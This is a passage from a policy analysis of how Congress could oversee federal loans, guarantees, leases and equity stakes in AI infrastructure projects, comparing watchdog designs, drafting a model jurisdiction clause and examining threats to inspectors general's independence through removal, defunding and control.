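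The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC) was due to close in September 2025. That July, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act extended it to September 2034, gave it $88 million and added the Act's own spending to what it oversees. The Act also put $1 billion into the Energy Department's loan office, so PRAC may already have some authority over the department's newer loans. Having many members has not protected the committee from pressure. President Trump displaced its first chair within days in 2020, and in 2025 the White House budget office withheld money from CIGIE, the council of inspectors general that PRAC belongs to.

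### Standing offices, GAO and congressional panels

The simplest option is to give the standing inspectors general more money, as Congress did in the stimulus law and the CARES Act. They already have offices, procedures and access to records, and each chooses what to examine. But they hire at the normal federal pace, and each can still oversee only its own agency. The 2016 law also requires CIGIE to resolve jurisdictional disputes between inspectors general. That helps when two offices claim the same subject, but in the example campus neither would claim the link between the guarantee and the purchases.

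GAO can look at both departments. It chooses some subjects itself but depends on Congress for most of its work, through committee requests or laws that require a report. It can work quickly when Congress asks. The bank rescue law, for example, required it to report every 60 days. GAO cannot bring criminal cases and refers suspected crimes to others. Bowen distinguished SIGIR's short audits from the broader programme reviews that GAO usually does, and a broad review may well finish after the decision it concerns.

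Congress can also appoint its own panel. For the bank rescue, congressional leaders chose a five-member Congressional Oversight Panel, which published its first report within ten weeks of the law's passage. It had no subpoena power, but it could value assets. In July 2009 it estimated that 11 small banks had bought back warrants from the Treasury for only 66 per cent of their value. The example campus has warrants too, and an ordinary audit team may not know how to price them.

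The CARES Act copied this design less successfully. Its Congressional Oversight Commission also had five seats, but the Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader had to agree on the chair. They never did, so the commission worked without one. Giving one named person the power to appoint the chair would avoid this, but would make the commission somewhat less balanced between the parties.

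### Assessors whom the companies pay

A law or contract can require a company to pay an outside engineer, accountant or technical specialist to check its work. This is quick and costs the public very little. The assessor examines whatever the contract specifies and cannot compel anyone else to hand over records. The main danger is that the company will choose a lenient assessor. Before 2008, the issuers of mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and many securities with top ratings later collapsed.

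Who chooses the assessor may matter more than who pays. Factories in Gujarat, India, normally picked and paid their own pollution auditors. In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan took a random group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories later polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each one contributed.

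The Energy Department's loan office already has outside engineers and lawyers examine projects at the applicant's expense. They advise the department on whether to lend, but it is not their job to judge the department's decision. An inspector general could use their reports as evidence but would still have to assess the deal separately.

### Two proposals before Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Fraud Prevention and Accountability Act* (H.R. 8312, 2026) would create the permanent Treasury inspector general for fraud that Representative Pete Sessions proposed. In the version that came out of committee on 3 June, the president would appoint the inspector general with the Senate's consent. The office could audit and investigate "covered funds" across agencies and help other inspectors general who asked. It would have a data platform that incorporated PRAC's as far as practicable.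 A committee of other inspectors general would advise it on risks that span agencies, and could suggest that Congress widen the definition of covered funds. The bill would also require the Treasury to run a data analysis centre, which it already has the option to do but has not done.

The attention to fraud is understandable, since GAO's *Nine Ways Congress Can Combat Fraud in the Federal Government* estimates that fraud costs the federal government $233 billion to $521 billion a year. But Newhouse reported that the House Democrats who objected to the bill over political influence also worried about privacy.

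The worry about influence seems reasonable, because the president could remove the new inspector general under the same provisions that failed to prevent the 2025 dismissals, and this one official would have access to data from across the government. However, under the bill, agency inspectors general would keep their own powers, and the Treasury could use its data programme to detect fraud and improper payments but not for enforcement or policy analysis.

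A more basic problem for AI infrastructure is that the bill's tools suit programmes with many recipients. Screening payees against a database of known fraudsters would not reveal a badly priced guarantee. The new office could also review whether programmes use covered funds economically and effectively, so it might eventually examine such problems, but it would have to balance that work against a very large amount of fraud.

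The second proposal concerns the Pentagon's equity stakes. Washington Technology's *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* describes the defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. It would:

- let the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital buy shares through a dedicated account, with a cap of $500 million on investments;
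- limit the Pentagon to 40 per cent of all the equity invested in a company;
- require notice to Congress, and a review of ownership and conflicts of interest before any money goes out;
- rule out board seats and voting rights;
- set up an oversight board, the Economic Defense Unit, to meet quarterly and enforce briefing requirements.

These rules mostly govern the investor. They would give an inspector general clear standards to audit against, but the board would not replace an independent auditor. The account could buy stakes only in critical minerals, materials and chemicals, and in batteries, so it could not invest in a data centre. Pentagon rules also would not cover the Commerce Department's stake in Intel, which cost nearly 18 times the proposed cap. The ban on board seats reduces conflicts of interest, but it also leaves the government knowing less about a company it partly owns.

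Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026. Searches found no Senate action on H.R. 8312 after the House passed it in June. The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing that bill with the Senate committee's version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists no compromise text, and searches found none elsewhere. Bills not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

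### Comparing them on the example campus

| Body | Who decides what to examine | Can it cross agencies? | How fast it can start | How it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special inspector general | Its head, within the statute | Yes, if the statute allows | Weeks to several months after the law | SIGAR's poor first years; SIGIR's staff left as closure neared |
| Lead inspector general | The participating offices, in a joint plan | Yes, among the offices that the law names | At once in theory; 108 days in a 2025 case | Took 18 months to apply to Ukraine |
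| Committee of inspectors general | Mostly each member | Yes, by pooling staff and data | Months; longer for data tools | PRAC found suspect loans years after payment |
| Standing inspectors general with more money | Each inspector general | No | At once with existing staff | No office examines the whole deal |
| GAO | Mostly committees and laws | Yes | Soon after a request, but broad reviews are slow | Congress let the Recovery Board's analysis centre lapse despite its warning |
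| Congressional panel | Its members | Yes, within the programme | About two months for the bank rescue | The CARES Act commission never had a chair |
| Private assessors | Whoever writes the contract | No | Probably weeks | Top ratings for bad mortgage securities |

For the example campus, an auditor would want to know how much the company relies on the Defense Department's purchases to repay its guaranteed loans. If the loans carry 6 per cent interest, the company will owe $240 million a year in interest once it has drawn all $4 billion, and the Defense Department's $300 million a year would cover that by itself. The auditor would also want to know whether the Energy Department took this into account when it estimated its losses at 5 per cent, and what it expects to happen when the purchases end after five years.

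Start-up time matters less than one might expect. If either audit takes six months, a lead inspector general who needed 108 days to start would report between months 9 and 10, and a new special inspector general who needed four months would report at month 10. In both cases, the company would have drawn $1.6 billion, with $2.4 billion still to come.

The larger delay comes from Congress. If Congress started debating the law only when the loan closed and took a year to pass it, the special inspector general would report at month 22. By then the company would have drawn $3.2 billion. If it had failed at month 20, the audit would arrive two months too late. A permanent office, or a lead arrangement already in law, would avoid this delay.

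The cost of a special inspector general is hard to justify for a single campus. Bowen's core staff and smallest temporary team would together cost about $13 million a year in 2010 prices, around a seventh of what the Energy Department's inspector general requested to cover the entire department. A lead arrangement seems a better fit. Energy's inspector general would lead, because that department holds the guarantee and the lease, and the Pentagon's would be the associate. The case for a special office would be stronger if there were dozens of deals across Energy, Defense and Commerce, or if the standing offices were too weak to do the work. Energy's office may already be close to too weak, given its planned staff cuts, and it could lead a joint audit only if Congress paid for extra auditors.

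## Writing the law that says what the watchdog may examine

The law has to define the jurisdiction of whichever body Congress chooses to oversee AI infrastructure partnerships. The four special inspectors general had quite different jurisdictions. Congress had to widen those of SIGIR and SIGTARP, and SIGPR spent much of its first year in a dispute over its own.

### The four clauses

| Office | What the clause covered, in plain words | Where it fell short |
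|---|---|---|
| SIGIR | Programmes paid for from one account, the Iraq Relief and Reconstruction Fund | Missed reconstruction money in other accounts |
| SIGAR | Any agency's major contract, grant, agreement or other funding mechanism for rebuilding Afghanistan or helping its people | Left some room to argue about what was "major" |
| SIGTARP | The Treasury's purchase, management and sale of assets under the bank rescue, and its management of a related insurance programme | Left other actions under the rescue law in doubt |
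| SIGPR | The Treasury's loans, guarantees and other investments, and its management of programmes, under "this Act" | Did not make clear which act |

SIGIR first oversaw the programmes of the occupation government. After that government dissolved in 2004, Congress tied the office's remit to a named fund, according to the statute's text in SIGIR's *Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction*. The 2003 law provided $18.4 billion for reconstruction, but the total eventually reached about $60 billion, and agencies didn't keep all of it in one account.

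Congress first tried to fix the problem in 2006 by declaring that other Iraq reconstruction money would count as part of the fund, according to Government Executive's *Iraq reconstruction oversight office to expand, then disband* (2006). But the amendment covered only money for fiscal year 2006. The same law set a 2007 closing date for the office, which Congress later dropped. The lasting fix was a short amendment in January 2008 that replaced the fund's name with "for the reconstruction of Iraq", as recorded in Wifcon's *Modification of Authorities Relating to the Office of the Special Inspector General*.

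The same 2008 law created SIGAR and defined its jurisdiction by purpose from the start. The definition covered money that any agency made available to any public or private body to build infrastructure in Afghanistan, establish institutions there, or provide goods and services to its people. Congress could therefore open a new account without amending SIGAR's statute. The definition excluded the $763 billion that the United States spent on fighting the war, because that spending was not reconstruction.

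This breadth let SIGAR examine questions that the Defense Department's inspector general could answer only in part. Congress appropriated nearly $90 billion for Afghan security forces. The department's inspector general could audit how it trained and equipped them, but whether Afghanistan could sustain them also depended on civilian programmes at other agencies, which SIGAR could examine too. SIGAR published 16 reports on lessons from whole areas of the effort, such as security assistance and anticorruption, and found that pressure to spend quickly had increased corruption and made programmes less effective. No audit of a single department could have established that for the whole effort. But SIGAR did not set up the programme that produced these reports until 2016, eight years after it got the authority.

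SIGTARP's clause instead listed the transactions it could examine. In April 2009, six months after the bank rescue became law, Congress added a catch-all that, according to the U.S. Code, let SIGTARP examine "any action taken" under the main part of the rescue law, except actions under four listed sections. One of those sections created the Congressional Oversight Panel, so the exception kept SIGTARP from auditing that panel.

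SIGPR's clause closely resembles SIGTARP's original one. The important difference is that SIGPR's refers twice to "this Act", whereas SIGTARP's refers to two numbered sections of the rescue law, one for buying assets and one for insuring them.

### The dispute over "this Act"

The CARES Act was more than 300 pages long and had two divisions. Division A contained several smaller laws with their own titles. One of these, the Coronavirus Economic Stabilization Act, gave the Treasury $500 billion for loans and investments and also created SIGPR. "This Act" could therefore mean either that smaller law or all of Division A.

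In August 2020, SIGPR's head, Brian Miller, claimed authority over all of the Treasury's programmes in Division A. The two most important were the Payroll Support Program, which helped airlines pay their workers, and the Coronavirus Relief Fund for state and local governments. Miller acknowledged that others might disagree with his reading of the law, and the Treasury's inspector general and its lawyers did.

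In late December, SIGPR announced an evaluation of the relief fund and invited the Treasury's inspector general to join. The inspector general declined and asked the Treasury's lawyers to rule on SIGPR's jurisdiction. Miller objected that a department should not decide who may audit it. In mid-January, SIGPR took the question to the Justice Department, while the Treasury's inspector general took it to GAO and then asked CIGIE to mediate. According to SIGPR, CIGIE could mediate between offices that both had jurisdiction, but could not decide whether one of them had it.

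Meanwhile SIGPR could not get the data. The Treasury's lawyers told it to ask the Treasury's inspector general, who refused to cooperate. Once the matter was with the Justice Department, the Treasury would answer only general questions about the two programmes.

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued its ruling, *Authority of the Special Inspector General for Pandemic Recovery to Oversee Programs*, on 29 April 2021. It called the question "close" but decided that "this Act" meant only the smaller law.

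Much of the argument concerned a rule at the front of the CARES Act, under which "this Act" in any division refers "only to the provisions of that division." SIGPR read "this Act" as the whole division, while the Justice Department's lawyers said it could not cover more than the division and might cover less. They compared the rule to one saying that "Kansas City area" refers only to places in Kansas, which would exclude the Missouri suburbs but wouldn't make every town in Kansas part of the area.

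The lawyers then looked for signs of what Congress had wanted. The smaller law had its own title, and its money paid for SIGPR. The phrase "loans, loan guarantees, and other investments" appeared in SIGPR's clause and throughout the smaller law, but nowhere else in Division A. Senators had demanded more oversight because they worried about the $500 billion fund in particular.

SIGPR reasonably replied that a neighbouring section told the Congressional Oversight Commission to oversee "this subtitle", which plainly meant the smaller law, so "this Act" presumably meant something else. The lawyers accepted that this argument had "some force" but were reluctant to rely on small differences of wording in "a massive statute put together in a few days during an emergency."

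SIGPR also argued that the narrow reading made half of its clause redundant. If "this Act" covered only lending programmes, the clause didn't need to mention the Treasury's management of "any program" as well as its loans. The lawyers answered that the extra words covered administrative work not directly related to loans. A simpler explanation may be that the drafters adapted the clause from SIGTARP's statute, where the second half covers the insurance programme. If they hurriedly replaced both section numbers with "this Act", they would have created the overlap by accident.

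The Justice Department's reading seems somewhat stronger, mainly because of the drafting history. But Congress could have avoided the dispute by listing the programmes SIGPR was to oversee.

### What SIGPR did with what was left

SIGPR dropped its evaluation of the relief fund and its audit of a Treasury loan of up to $10 billion to the Postal Service. It also had to close or hand over some criminal investigations. It could still oversee the Treasury's 35 direct loans and the Main Street programme, which had 1,830 borrowers. Congress had cancelled $429 billion of unused lending money in December 2020. The American Rescue Plan of March 2021 gave the Treasury about $350 billion more for state, local and tribal governments, but did not give SIGPR oversight of any of it.

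Miller said the result was reduced oversight. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee replied that it and the Treasury's inspector general still covered both disputed programmes. SIGPR might not have added much anyway. It started with $25 million for five years and hired its first special agent only in late December 2020. In January 2022 it warned that the money would run out that July (SIGPR, *Quarterly Report*, 2022), and Congress later provided more.

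The office did useful work on the loans it still oversaw. In its last audit memorandum, it doubted that the Treasury would recover its whole investment in Main Street lending, where losses had reached about $1.36 billion by the end of 2024, more than $1 billion of it since the start of 2023. Nine of the direct loans, with about $49.7 million outstanding, were in default. Investigators also helped convict an Oklahoma borrower who had used a Main Street loan to build a home and buy a luxury SUV.

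But much of SIGPR's work was outside its own programmes. Five of its agents worked part-time on PRAC's fraud task force. SIGPR received 106 hotline complaints in the last quarter of 2024, and its table lists none of them under direct loans or Main Street lending. By then, courts had ordered $138.7 million in restitution in its cases, $109.7 million of it in that quarter. In the largest case SIGPR described that quarter, a phone company had defrauded a telephone subsidy and a small business programme of more than $127 million. Most of the restitution therefore probably came from fraud outside SIGPR's own programmes.

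By the time it closed, SIGPR's work had led to 71 indictments, 32 guilty pleas and 18 sentencings, according to Government Executive. Its agents were productive, but the clause had given them only a small part of the pandemic money to oversee.

### Choices for the drafters

Defining the watchdog's remit by the purpose of the spending stays useful longer than defining it by fund or by law, as the Iraq amendments show. But it can be hard to decide which spending serves that purpose. Power plants are the hardest case for AI infrastructure, because most also serve homes and other businesses. Agencies' own labels are a poor guide, as the Duane Arnold reactor loan showed. A test based on who has contracted for the electricity would be harder to avoid.

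It is also safer for drafters to define support with both a list of forms and a general phrase. The list makes it hard for an agency to deny that a guarantee, for example, counts as support, and the general phrase can cover new forms that the list would miss, such as the Army's exchange of land for computing. Courts often read general words after a list as covering only similar things, so drafters should specify that support need not resemble the examples.

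Private partners need separate attention. A borrower could pay a sister company $80 million from a guaranteed loan for cooling equipment worth $50 million. An auditor with jurisdiction over the borrower alone could see the payment but might have trouble establishing what the equipment was worth. Congress dealt with a similar problem in May 2009, when the Treasury was setting up investment funds with private firms. Under the U.S. Code, SIGTARP had access to all the books of each fund, and managers had to identify investors who held 10 per cent or more, directly or through affiliates. (The section on getting records takes up how a watchdog enforces such access.)

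The watchdog's remit should automatically include money that Congress adds later. The clause should expressly cover support under any law, including future ones, because if it states only a broad purpose, an agency could still argue that a new programme belongs only to its standing inspector general. It should never say "this Act" without defining the term.

### A model clause

In plain words, a clause for AI infrastructure partnerships might read:

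1. The inspector general may audit and investigate federal support for any AI infrastructure project if the support exposes the public to at least $100 million in total. This applies whichever agencies provide it and whichever laws authorise it, including later laws.
2. Support means anything of value that an agency provides, promises or gives up, whether or not it spends appropriated money. Examples are grants, loans, guarantees, leases, shares, warrants and purchase commitments. Other arrangements count even if they are unlike these. Tax relief open to businesses in general does not count.
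3. An AI infrastructure project is a privately run data centre, a factory making chips for data centres, or a power plant or transmission line with more than half its capacity under contract to data centres. An agency's description of the project does not settle the question.
4. The inspector general may examine how agencies chose, priced and managed the support. The same authority covers what the recipient, its parent companies, subsidiaries, affiliates and contractors did with it.
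5. The total in paragraph 1 adds up all agencies' support for a project, with guarantees at face value, purchase commitments for their full term and land at its market rent.
6. Standing inspectors general keep their existing jurisdiction. If two offices disagree about who may examine something, the chair of CIGIE decides within 30 days, and agencies keep supplying records in the meantime.

The $100 million and 50 per cent figures are judgement calls. Duane Arnold would be covered, assuming its contract with Google takes most of its capacity. The $26.5 billion package for Southern Company would probably not be covered, and would stay with the Energy Department's inspector general. A 25 per cent threshold would cover more power projects but also create more overlap.

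### Testing it on the example campus

| Part of the deal | Clause limited to appropriated funds | SIGPR's clause, adapted to the Energy Department | Model clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land lease | Probably outside, because no money goes out | Outside | Covered |
| $4 billion guarantee | Perhaps only the $200 million estimated cost | Covered | Covered in full |
| Warrants | Outside, because the government pays nothing for them | Covered if Energy holds them and they count as investments | Covered |
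| $1.5 billion of computing purchases | Covered | Outside, because the Defense Department is the buyer | Covered |

A clause that let the watchdog examine only appropriated funds would cover at most $1.7 billion of the $5.5 billion exposure, or about 31 per cent. If the company paid the guarantee's estimated cost itself, the figure would fall to $1.5 billion. The watchdog would have a much stronger claim to examine the guarantee if the company failed at month 20 and the government had to repay the lenders $3.2 billion, but by then it would be too late to change the terms.

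The adapted SIGPR clause would cover more of the money, since it includes the whole guarantee. But it would still exclude the Defense Department's purchases, so only the model clause would let one office see that those purchases help repay the guaranteed loans.

### Overlap with standing inspectors general

The law could also easily be too broad. A clause covering "any federal activity related to AI" would include agencies' software purchases, research at national laboratories and classified weapons programmes. Standing inspectors general already oversee all of these. Officials would get duplicate requests for records, and a small new office would have little time left for the large deals it was meant to examine.

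Even the model clause overlaps with the jurisdiction of the Energy and Defense inspectors general on every part of the campus. The overlap is deliberate, because neither of them can follow the deal into the other's department. But the law has to make clear that the jurisdiction is shared, because the Treasury's inspector general argued in 2021 that giving a programme to one inspector general shuts out another, and the Justice Department's lawyers did not settle the point.

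SIGTARP's statute told it to coordinate with five named inspectors general and any others as appropriate. *Oversight of Reconstruction Contracts in Afghanistan* (Bowen, 2010) describes a council that SIGIR's head created for the offices working in Iraq, which met quarterly. Such arrangements work when the offices are willing, but the Treasury's inspector general turned down a joint task force that SIGPR proposed. The model clause therefore includes a decision-maker and a deadline. An agency might still take a dispute to the Justice Department, but it would have to keep handing over records while it waited.

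SIGPR's dispute lasted four months, from the announcement of the relief fund evaluation to the ruling. If a similar dispute over the example campus began at month 10, it would end at month 14, two months after the company drew another $800 million. With a 30-day limit, the decision would come at month 11, before the company drew that money.

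## Protecting the watchdog from removal, defunding and control

Even a watchdog with a well-drafted jurisdiction depends on others to appoint its head, fund its work and provide much of its staff. An auditor who criticised the Energy Department's guarantee for the example campus could annoy the department, the White House and members of Congress whose states were getting the jobs. Departments, presidents and Congress have all used their powers against watchdogs since 2006. Current law mostly delays these actions or makes them public, and prevents very few.

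### Who appoints

By law, inspectors general must be chosen without regard to political affiliation, for their integrity and ability in fields such as auditing, law and investigations. CIGIE recommends candidates, but its recommendations aren't binding. The president appoints 35 of the 70 permanent inspectors general with the Senate's consent, and agency heads appoint the other 35, according to the Congressional Research Service.

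GAO's general counsel argued in 2009 that an inspector general is more independent the further the appointer is from the agency under audit. This seems sensible, but SIGIR is a partial counterexample. The Secretary of Defense appointed its head, Stuart Bowen, who had earlier worked for President George W. Bush, yet Bowen published audits that embarrassed the department. The person appointed may matter more than the method of appointment, though this gives lawmakers little guidance in drafting a statute.

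Senate consent lets senators reject a bad nominee, but it is a weak filter for partisanship when one party holds both the White House and the Senate. In 2025, the president nominated Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, as inspector general of the Labor Department. In NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, 11 current and former staff say that some of the newer inspectors general have promoted the president and his appointees in ways that breach their offices' independence. Staff who talk to reporters are probably unhappier than most, so these accounts can't show how common the problem is.

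Confirmation also takes time. The Congressional Research Service reports that vacancies remained high in 2025 and 2026, partly because of the pace of nominations and Senate action on them.

### Who removes, and on what notice

The president can remove most Senate-confirmed inspectors general for any reason, and could remove past special inspectors general too. The president must only write to both houses of Congress 30 days beforehand, give a "substantive rationale", and disclose any open or completed inquiry into the inspector general. Congress first required advance notice in 2008, and in 2022 it required fuller reasons and limited the president's power to put an inspector general on leave instead of removing them. President Biden removed the Railroad Retirement Board's inspector general under the new rules in 2024.

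On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed inspectors general across the government by a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". The agencies then cut the dismissed officials off from devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The Congressional Research Service counts 18 removals, none with the required notice. President Reagan had also dismissed all the sitting inspectors general in 1981, though he later rehired some. *Undoing Accountability*, a report by Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of the removals, calculates that Trump has now removed more inspectors general than all other presidents combined.

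Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. The Justice Department replied that the president could remove them "at any time and with no preconditions." It pointed out that the notice requirement is in a separate sentence from the removal power, as AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reports.

On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes concluded that the president had almost certainly broken the law by removing the inspectors general without giving Congress notice. Government Executive (2025) reported that she called the missing notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach". She refused to reinstate the inspectors general because the president could send the notice and remove them all again 30 days later, and losing 30 days in office was not the kind of irreparable harm that justifies a court order.

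Reyes postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. In July 2026, after that decision, the judge set a schedule for both sides' final motions, so the case may still produce a ruling on pay. It has not yet produced anything that would deter a president who wants to remove inspectors general quickly. CBS News reported that by the time of the September ruling, the president had nominated replacements at five agencies and the Senate had confirmed one. Senators had asked the White House for the missing reasons but had received no answer.

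The statute's main defect is that it does not say what happens if the president skips the notice. A new law could bar agencies from paying a replacement until 30 days after Congress receives a proper notice. A president might challenge this rule in court, but it would leave the removal power intact and give the White House a practical reason to send the notice.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves

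A stronger rule would let the president remove a watchdog only "for cause", usually meaning inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court made it much harder for Congress to adopt one. President Trump had removed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission despite such a rule, and the Court held by six votes to three that the rule was unconstitutional.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning. The Constitution gives "the executive power" to one president, so officers who use part of that power must answer to the president. In the Court's view, they do so only if the president can remove them at will. The Federal Trade Commission issues binding rules, decides cases and sues people in federal court, and the Court counted all three as executive. The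 decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed Congress to protect the commissioners from at-will removal.

The decision changes very little for existing inspectors general, because almost none had protection from removal without cause. The Postal Service's inspector general is an exception, and can be removed only for cause and with the written agreement of seven of the nine postal governors and three members of the Postal Regulatory Commission. The Congressional Research Service thinks the decision's effect on a new office is unclear.

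Whether the office can be protected from removal could depend largely on what it does. The Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties". An inspector general who subpoenas a developer's records and employs agents who can make arrests seems to fit that description fairly well. An office that only audited government programmes and published reports would have a better argument for protection. The Court observed that some offices created by Congress may carry no executive power at all, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Reshapes Independent Agency Removals, Carves Out Fed* (2026), a law firm's summary.

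The decision also did not settle whether "inferior officers", who work under another official below the president, can be protected from removal. The Court had previously accepted some protection for inferior officers with limited duties and no role in making policy. A special inspector general under a department head might qualify, but would then work for the person whose decisions it had to audit. So to get "for cause" protection, the office would have to give up something it needs, either its investigative powers or its distance from the department.

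On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld similar protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of that institution's "distinct historical tradition," which a new watchdog for data centres could hardly claim to share.

Congress can still impose procedures, such as the quorums and supermajority votes that the Congressional Research Service mentions for multi-member commissions. A committee like PRAC could, for example, require two-thirds of its members to agree before anyone cancels an audit already under way. The president could still remove members, but a compliant chair could not cancel such an audit alone.

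### Who fills a vacancy

The easiest way to control an office may be to choose its temporary head. In March 2020 CIGIE's chair chose Glenn Fine, the Pentagon's acting inspector general, to lead PRAC. About a week later, President Trump named a different acting inspector general at the Pentagon. This returned Fine to his job as deputy there and disqualified him from leading PRAC, without the president needing any power over the committee itself.

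The rules are tighter now. An inspector general can name a "first assistant" who takes over automatically when the post falls vacant. The president can choose someone else, but must give Congress 30 days' notice first. That person must also meet conditions such as having worked in an inspector general's office for at least 90 of the 365 days before the vacancy. These rules would have delayed Fine's replacement by a month if the president had obeyed them. In 2025 the president replaced acting inspectors general at five agencies, according to Government Executive's *Inspectors general targeted for funding cuts in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026).

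People disagree about how much an acting head matters. CIGIE told the Senate in 2016 that a permanent inspector general has more authority to set policy than an acting one and will always seem more independent. In a GAO survey, some inspectors general and staff thought acting heads were just as independent, since they have the same legal powers and are typically career officials.

Both views could be right about different people. A deputy with a secure career job has little reason to please the White House, but an acting head who hopes for the permanent post has a strong reason to. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a think tank critical of the administration, describes a whistleblower's allegation, which may be wrong, that the Social Security Administration's acting inspector general had an informal policy of not contradicting the Department of Government Efficiency, the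 administration's cost-cutting group.

Automatic succession also fails if the White House can dismiss the deputy. *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (Furman, 2026) concerned a similar dismissal. The Justice Department dismissed Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor for nearly ten years, by email, citing the president's constitutional powers. Civil service law, which covers millions of employees, allows dismissal only for reasons that promote "the efficiency of the service" and requires notice and a chance to respond. The government argued that these limits were unconstitutional if they prevented her dismissal.

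Judge Furman ruled that such firings violate both civil service law and the separation of powers (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). The ruling is encouraging for career deputies, but it is one trial court's decision, and the Congressional Research Service lists civil service protections among the things *Slaughter* may have put in doubt.

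### Who releases the money

The president proposes an office's budget, Congress appropriates the money, and the White House budget office then releases it through a process called apportionment.

The law gives permanent inspectors general some protection at the first two stages. Congress sees the inspector general's original request, the president's proposal and any complaint that the president's figure would "substantially inhibit" the work. Inspectors general at the larger agencies also have their own accounts, so an agency cannot easily move their money elsewhere. It is unclear whether the budget rules covered the special inspectors general, and their statutes did not require separate accounts. A new statute would need to include both protections.

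For fiscal year 2027, the president proposed giving inspector general offices in Cabinet departments an average of 12 per cent less than they had in fiscal 2024. Congress makes the final decision, and on average it has declined to make such cuts since 2024.

The apportionment stage has almost no protection. In September 2025 the budget office decided not to release CIGIE's money, which effectively shut the council for more than a month. Oversight.gov, the public library of inspector general reports, went offline, along with the websites CIGIE hosted for many individual offices, including web forms for reporting fraud. Two senior Republican senators, Susan Collins and Charles Grassley, wrote to the budget director about it on 29 September, and the money arrived in November.

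CIGIE's member offices pay into a fund with no expiry date, but the budget office didn't release the money. Multi-year funding, a common recommendation for protecting watchdogs, would therefore not have helped CIGIE.

Congress can go further and close an office. The 2006 defence act would have ended SIGIR on 1 October 2007, while billions of dollars of reconstruction money remained unspent. House negotiators added the provision late, and Senator Collins, who chaired the Senate's main oversight committee, said its inclusion was a surprise. Supporters of the provision said the standing inspectors general could take over. After newspapers reported it, Congress reversed the provision in December 2006 and again tied SIGIR's closure to the spending of the funds. Publicity worked then, but SIGIR was well known and had allies in both parties. A small new office that audited loan guarantees might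 have neither advantage.

### Who supervises

Under the Inspector General Act, an agency head has "general supervision" of the inspector general but in most cases may not stop an audit. SIGTARP's statute was less clear about its relationship with the Treasury. In April 2009 the Treasury asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel whether the Secretary had authority over SIGTARP. Neil Barofsky, who led SIGTARP, maintained that it was independent. Senator Grassley made the dispute public in June, and the Treasury withdrew the question later that year before getting an answer.

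SIGTARP stayed independent in practice, but no one ever ruled on whether it was legally independent. The risk was real, since the same legal office later ruled against SIGPR on its jurisdiction. One sentence would remove the doubt: "No officer outside the office may prevent, delay or end any audit or investigation."

A watchdog can also come under political control from within. The Congressional Research Service reports that some inspector general offices now have political appointees in management jobs below the inspector general, which it calls a marked departure from past practice. These appointees could influence what an office audits and how it words its findings, and outsiders would rarely know. A new statute could require that career staff fill every post below the head. This simple protection would probably be valuable, although career staff can have political loyalties too.

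A House bill, H.R. 9725, would abolish CIGIE and give its work, including training, standards and reviews of inspectors general, to the White House budget office. The House oversight committee approved the bill shortly before the August 2026 recess. The full House had no vote scheduled as of 24 September, according to American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026). The group opposes the bill, arguing that the budget office is too close to the president and lacks expertise in most of this work, especially law enforcement. The Project On Government Oversight, another watchdog group, makes a similar case in *Congress Should Reject Newest Attempt To Defang Watchdogs* (2026).

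The bill matters for any AI infrastructure watchdog because the lead arrangement, PRAC and the model clause on jurisdiction all assign duties to CIGIE's chair. If the bill passed, those duties might go to the budget office that withheld CIGIE's money. Drafters could name a fallback, such as a panel of the three longest-serving inspectors general.

### Fewer staff and fewer reports

In *Oversight diminished* (2026), the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that has criticised the administration's treatment of federal workers, tried to measure how the offices' work has changed. It counted the reports that Cabinet department offices listed for the first half of fiscal year 2026 and compared them with the average for 2020 to 2024. It took staffing figures from federal personnel data. The Partnership published the study in July and corrected it on 12 August.

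| Measure | Change in the average Cabinet department office | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 15 per cent fewer | Education, 66 per cent |
| Investigative reports | 25 per cent fewer | Housing and Urban Development, 59 per cent |
| Staff, December 2024 to May 2026 | 19 per cent fewer | Treasury, 31 per cent |

Eleven departments issued fewer audit reports than before, and two issued more. Eight of the 11 departments with relevant figures reported fewer investigations.

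The study shows a decline but is less convincing about the cause. The government shut down for 43 days in October and November 2025, nearly a quarter of the half-year studied. If every office had stopped all work, the shutdown alone could explain a 15 per cent fall in audits. The August correction accounted for the shutdown's effect on when offices released their semiannual reports, and separately revised the audit figures for the Department of Veterans Affairs. But the Partnership describes no adjustment to the audit or investigation counts for the shutdown itself.

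The staffing figures are better evidence that the shutdown was not the only cause. The three offices that lost the largest share of their staff (Treasury, Education, and Housing and Urban Development) also had the steepest falls in investigative reports, at 54 to 59 per cent. A shutdown that affected most departments would not obviously produce this pattern. However, three offices are a small sample, and the falls in reports were about twice as large as the falls in staff.

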